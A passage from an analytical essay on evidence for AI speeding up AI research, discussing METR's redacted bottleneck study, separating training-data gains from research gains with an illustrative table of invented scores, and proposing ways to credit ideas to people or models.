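The lack of evidence for a bottleneck is a better argument for short timelines. METR looked for limits on algorithms, training compute, experiments and data, and saw no evidence of any that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it isn't confident, because its understanding changed several times as it got more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't tell whether METR found good reasons to expect no bottleneck or just didn't find one in eleven weeks.

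Mowshowitz admits that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could appear. He is right that the result should count against people who expected little acceleration. He says that Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's staff were surprised too. The study shouldn't be ignored because its evidence is secret, but a forecast of under a year requires several further assumptions that METR didn't test.

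### Telling the two loops apart

The acceleration in Epoch's data probably comes more from the training cycle than from AI doing research. It began around the time companies started to use more reinforcement learning and models started to reason at length. Code per engineer at Anthropic stayed roughly constant until the end of 2024 and started to climb only in 2025. If other companies were similar, people found the new training methods without much help from AI, and those methods made progress faster.

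The acceleration METR measured came later, when AI was writing much of the code, so the research loop is a more plausible cause. But the training cycle also continued after October 2025, and each new model could produce better training data for the next even if nobody's research had improved. This could explain the acceleration even if training compute didn't grow faster, because better data can raise the benefit of every unit of compute.

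Some work is hard to assign to one loop. Suppose Claude writes 100,000 programming problems and checks the solutions by running them, and the next model trains on the results. That is the training cycle, but it is also AI doing research and development, because engineers once had to write such problems. If METR's 80% includes work like this, the figure combines the two loops.

A company could separate them by training four copies of one base model. It would vary the model that supplies the training answers and the methods used to train on them:

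| | Last year's methods | This year's methods |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from last year's model | 50% | 60% |
| Answers from this year's model | 53% | 64% |

In this example, which uses invented scores, better answers alone add 3 points and better methods alone add 10, so most of the progress came from research. Together they add 14, one point more than the sum, because the new methods make slightly better use of the new answers. If the two separate gains were reversed, Gwern's account of the training cycle would be better supported. All four copies would need the same base model and the same amount of training compute.

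The experiment would still not show whether people or AI had found the better methods. To find out, a company could give a new internal model to a random half of its research teams and let the other half keep the old one for a month or two. It should count only improvements that still work on a larger model, since lines of code and staff opinions have the problems already described. Teams with the new model would have to avoid sharing its ideas with the others, which may be the hardest part, and the company would have to accept slower work from half its staff.

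Less disruptive methods exist. METR's *Notes* lists an April 2026 analysis that separated human from agent contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Anthropic already records which employees deserve credit for which advances. It could also record whether a person or a model proposed each idea, designed the test and decided to keep the result. After a year, it could compare how much the ideas from each source had contributed to a released model. The comparison would need full-sized models, because an idea that works in a small experiment may fail at full scale, as happened with the supervision method that Anthropic's agents found.
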